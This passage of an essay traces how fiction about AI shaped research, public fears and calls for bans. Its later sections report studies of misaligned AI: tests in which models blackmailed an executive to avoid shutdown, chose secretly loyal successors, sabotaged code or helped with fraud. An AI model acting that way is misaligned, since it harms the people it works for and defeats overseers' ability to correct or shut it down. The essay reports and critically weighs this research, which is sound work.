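Hipple, by contrast, thinks the fiction of the 1950s and 1960s explored how people would react to a machine much more powerful than they are, and suggested that they would treat it as a god. He uses the theologian Rudolf Otto's term "the numinous" for the awe people feel before something mighty and wholly unlike themselves. C. S. Lewis explained the feeling by contrasting it with the fear of danger. Someone who hears that there is a tiger in the next room will be afraid of what it might do, but someone who hears that there is a mighty spirit in the room, and believes it, will feel something more like being very small.

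Much of Hipple's evidence comes from the original *Star Trek* series (1966–1969). In "The Apple", villagers feed and obey Vaal, a computer that controls their weather and strikes intruders with lightning. In "The Return of the Archons", a computer named Landru has ruled a calm and obedient people for thousands of years. Captain Kirk persuades Landru that it is harming the people, and it destroys itself. By Hipple's account, a god in *Star Trek* is "a will that cannot be straightforwardly disputed", whether it belongs to a computer, an alien or the real Apollo. The same idea appears in the film of *Colossus*, when the head of the CIA calls the computer a persistent devil and the President tells him not to personalise it, because "the next stop is deification."

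These scenes, including the villagers' worship of Vaal, are good evidence of what screenwriters expected, but not of how real people would behave. Hipple gives fewer real cases. Some people who talked to Weizenbaum's ELIZA insisted that it understood them, which falls well short of worship. He also mentions Way of the Future, a church for worshipping AI that appeared in 2017, before the kind of machine it meant to worship existed. Its founder, the engineer Anthony Levandowski, closed it a few years later and then announced that he was reviving it.

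Worship and unreadable purposes don't always go together. The villagers who worship Vaal know that it wants to be fed, while Wheat and his wife have no idea what their machine wants and grumble about it rather than worship it. Still, Hipple has noticed a real danger, because awe discourages questions. Calvin shows something like this awe when she says that only the Machines know the ultimate good of humanity and finds the thought wonderful.

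### Twenty researchers and their books

If stories shaped AI research, researchers should be able to say how. *What AI researchers read*, by Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard, is a pilot study based on interviews with twenty AI researchers in Britain about their leisure reading. They found that literature mattered in six ways: choosing a research topic, choosing a career, feeling part of a community, explaining research to others, thinking about ethics, and imagining future societies.

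The examples are more modest than the usual legends. One researcher said that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* had made his team want a cooler interface but hadn't given them their ideas. Another, who worked on machines that respond to emotion, had learned about human behaviour from Agatha Christie. A third had wanted to become a real Susan Calvin. One research centre had named two common areas after Isaac Asimov and the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks, and a researcher there took this as a hint to read them.

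Dillon (2022), in *Tell me what you read (or watch)*, writes that claims of direct influence are very rare and often turn out to be wrong or less clear than they seem. Arthur C. Clarke, for example, proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to a technical magazine, although people often say he invented it in a story. Dillon does report one attempt to build something from Clarke's fiction, in which Marvin Minsky spent six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory trying unsuccessfully to design a space elevator.

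Twenty people are enough to show that such influences exist but not how common they are. Even if one AI researcher in seven owed a career to Jack Williamson, a random group of twenty would have about a one-in-twenty chance of including none of them. The researchers were also relying on memory, and people tend to remember a favourite book better than a dull lecture. Dillon wants larger studies and more work on which stories influence which people. Above all, the interviews were about influence on research, not fear. To study fear, researchers would have to ask people who worry about AI where the worry came from, and compare them with colleagues who don't worry.

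There is other evidence that reading mattered to people in the field. *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI* (Wiscomb, 2021) uses the papers of Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, to argue that literature influenced his life and work. But literature includes much more than robot stories, and people can love a book and ignore much of what is in it. Nautilus points out that Elon Musk has called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Iain Banks described, although Banks's utopia has no place for billionaires.

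### Asking the public

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal studied 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted the hopes and fears about AI they found into four pairs. They paired the hope that AI would let people live much longer with the fear that it would make them less human. Likewise, they paired freedom from work with becoming useless, satisfied desires with alienation from other people, and power over enemies with an AI uprising.

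In a survey published in 2019, Cave, Dihal and their colleague Kate Coughlan put these eight ideas to 1,078 people in Britain. Only two, an easier life and a longer life, excited people more than they worried them. Even the other two hopes caused more worry than excitement. A quarter of the respondents thought that AI meant robots.

These results show that the public recognises and often dislikes the ideas in the stories, but they can't show that the stories are responsible. Someone may fear losing his job to a machine because he saw a film about it, or because his factory bought such a machine. The survey would have needed to record what people had read and watched, and even that might not settle the question. In 2018 the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter reported that Americans who had seen a greater number of frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to autonomous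 weapons. But people who already dislike such weapons may choose different films from those who don't.

In 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, published *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a report to which Cave, Dihal and Dillon contributed. It criticised English-language stories for giving AI a human body too often and for tending to depict either paradise or disaster, and it warned that this could misinform debate about research and regulation. A quarter of the public thought AI meant robots, which supports the criticism about bodies. But the report was based on workshops, not experiments, so its warning about debate is expert opinion.

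### Quoting the Butlerian Jihad

Herbert's revolt has become a name for giving up AI altogether. In 2021 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's essay "We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI" proposed making AI research taboo, much as human-animal hybrids are. In November 2024 the television series *Dune: Prophecy* brought the war against the thinking machines to a much larger audience. In its first episode, a boy horrifies party guests by bringing out a mechanical lizard. The series takes its history from the prequels, so its viewers are more likely to think of robot rulers than of the men with machines whom the Reverend Mother describes.

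Herbert's commandment appeals to people who want a ban because it is short and draws a line, at "the likeness of a man's mind". But that line would forbid a harmless chatbot that helps with homework. It might well allow COMPAS, which nobody would mistake for a mind, even though a judge who relies on COMPAS without understanding it is doing what the Reverend Mother warned against.

Real proposals are also less absolute than Herbert's commandment. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that it was safe and strong public support. Herbert's commandment has no such conditions and is still in force ten thousand years later.

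Opponents of a ban can quote Herbert as well, since the ban in *Dune* came out of a long religious war and left people under an emperor. Paul Atreides spends much of the book dreading another jihad, which he foresees his own followers waging in his name, so it would be strange to read the book as recommending holy war. Supporters can reply that the Mentats show what people learned to do without machines. *Dune* is not evidence of what a real ban would do, because Herbert decided the outcome of the fictional one.

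### Stories as training data

Stories about dangerous machines may also affect how real machines behave. Language models learn partly from text about AI that lies, schemes or refuses to let anyone turn it off. If a model learns from this text that AI usually behaves this way, it may do the same when told that it is an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this idea, known as self-fulfilling misalignment, in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training small models from scratch.

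Researchers made four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from the same text after the researchers filtered out most of what it said about AI, along with sinister non-human characters such as HAL. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which an AI faces a tempting choice. The AI behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then asked each model thousands of questions with two possible answers. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own.

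| What the model read | Bad choices, questions the invented documents covered | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text without talk about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

So the text about AI in a model's training data does affect its answers. But the filter removed news, technical papers and AI safety research as well as novels, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing stories like HAL's. Adding bad examples made little difference on the questions they covered and none on the others. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones, answered with a single letter, and did not have to act on their choices.

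The results became harder to explain after the usual further training in being helpful and safe. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI throughout the first stage now made bad choices 27 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the ordinary model. When the researchers added the bad examples only at the end of the first stage, the figure was 46 percent. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later, but they don't claim to understand the pattern.

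They also trained models on public-domain novels with a loyal AI written into them. In one, Huckleberry Finn has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. These novels helped much less than documents about the kinds of choices in the test. Most of a novel is about other things, and a small model may not apply a story about rafting down the Mississippi to a choice about designing a successor.

Anthropic attributes a bigger role to stories, saying that Claude learned to blackmail by reading ones about evil AI. In one of its 2025 tests, an AI reads an invented company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the AI down. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96 percent of trials. Other companies' models did so too, GPT-4.1 in 80 percent of trials and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading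 stories about evil AI* (2026).

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations and had not prepared it to act on its own, so it fell back on what it had learned in its original training. They think it took the test for the opening of a dramatic story, and that it "most likely" learned from science fiction how an AI behaves in such a story. The press was less careful, as in Leistner's *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts* (2026). Anthropic's shorter public account, *Teaching Claude why*, also attributes the behaviour to the original training but does not mention science fiction.

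The main evidence that stories shaped the model's behaviour is that training it on different material improved that behaviour. The researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and on invented stories about admirable AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although none of this material was about blackmail. But a remedy can work without revealing what caused the problem, and training without any fiction worked at least as well. When the researchers trained Claude on conversations in which it gave people thoughtful advice about their ethical dilemmas, bad behaviour in the tests fell to about zero.

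Claude also behaved worse when the AI in the test had a different name. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that it had left the character they trained and was acting on a more general idea of an AI. That is plausible, but the general idea could have come from news reports or essays on AI safety as easily as from novels. Even the blackmail could have other sources, since the web has many accounts of people who use a secret to save their jobs.

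Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but it also says that its checks cannot yet rule out a model choosing to do something catastrophic. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes other kinds of misconduct found since, in which leading models sabotaged code, helped with fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. HAL and Colossus did none of these things, so a model that had learned to misbehave from their stories would have had to go beyond what the stories depict.

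### Whether the stories mislead

Goode reports that several experts think sensational coverage of AI has detached public debate from reality. He agrees that popular science fiction has helped entrench the narrow idea that technology either serves or enslaves us. The complaint is fair, because Eric Loomis's risk score did neither, and someone watching for a robot uprising would have had no reason to examine it.

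But he also defends the stories. He argues that because AI is complicated and its future is uncertain, most people need something vivid to interest them before they will learn the facts. He calls such tales "evocative stories" and thinks critics should work out how to use them, or write better ones, because complaining about them won't bring anyone into the debate. However, he assumes the stories are necessary and doesn't test whether people who come to the subject through a film go on to learn anything.

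Anthropic's researchers seem to have agreed with him. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment team who said the blackmail exercise was meant to give them something to tell policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". The team was right about the effect, since the test became its most famous result. An executive who is having an affair and can switch the model off makes a better story than a gap in the training data, but readers can easily remember the blackmail and forget that the researchers made up the company, the executive and the affair.

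Goode's criticism fits the films better than the magazine stories. He lists *R.U.R.*, *2001*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, and says that in all of them a machine becomes conscious, rebels and turns into something other than what its makers intended. The humanoids, the watchbirds and Dick's factories keep doing the job their makers gave them instead of rebelling, and people suffer because nobody can stop them or change how they interpret it. Someone who had learned about AI from *The Terminator* would watch for a machine that turned against its makers, and might see nothing wrong with one that kept doing its assigned job.
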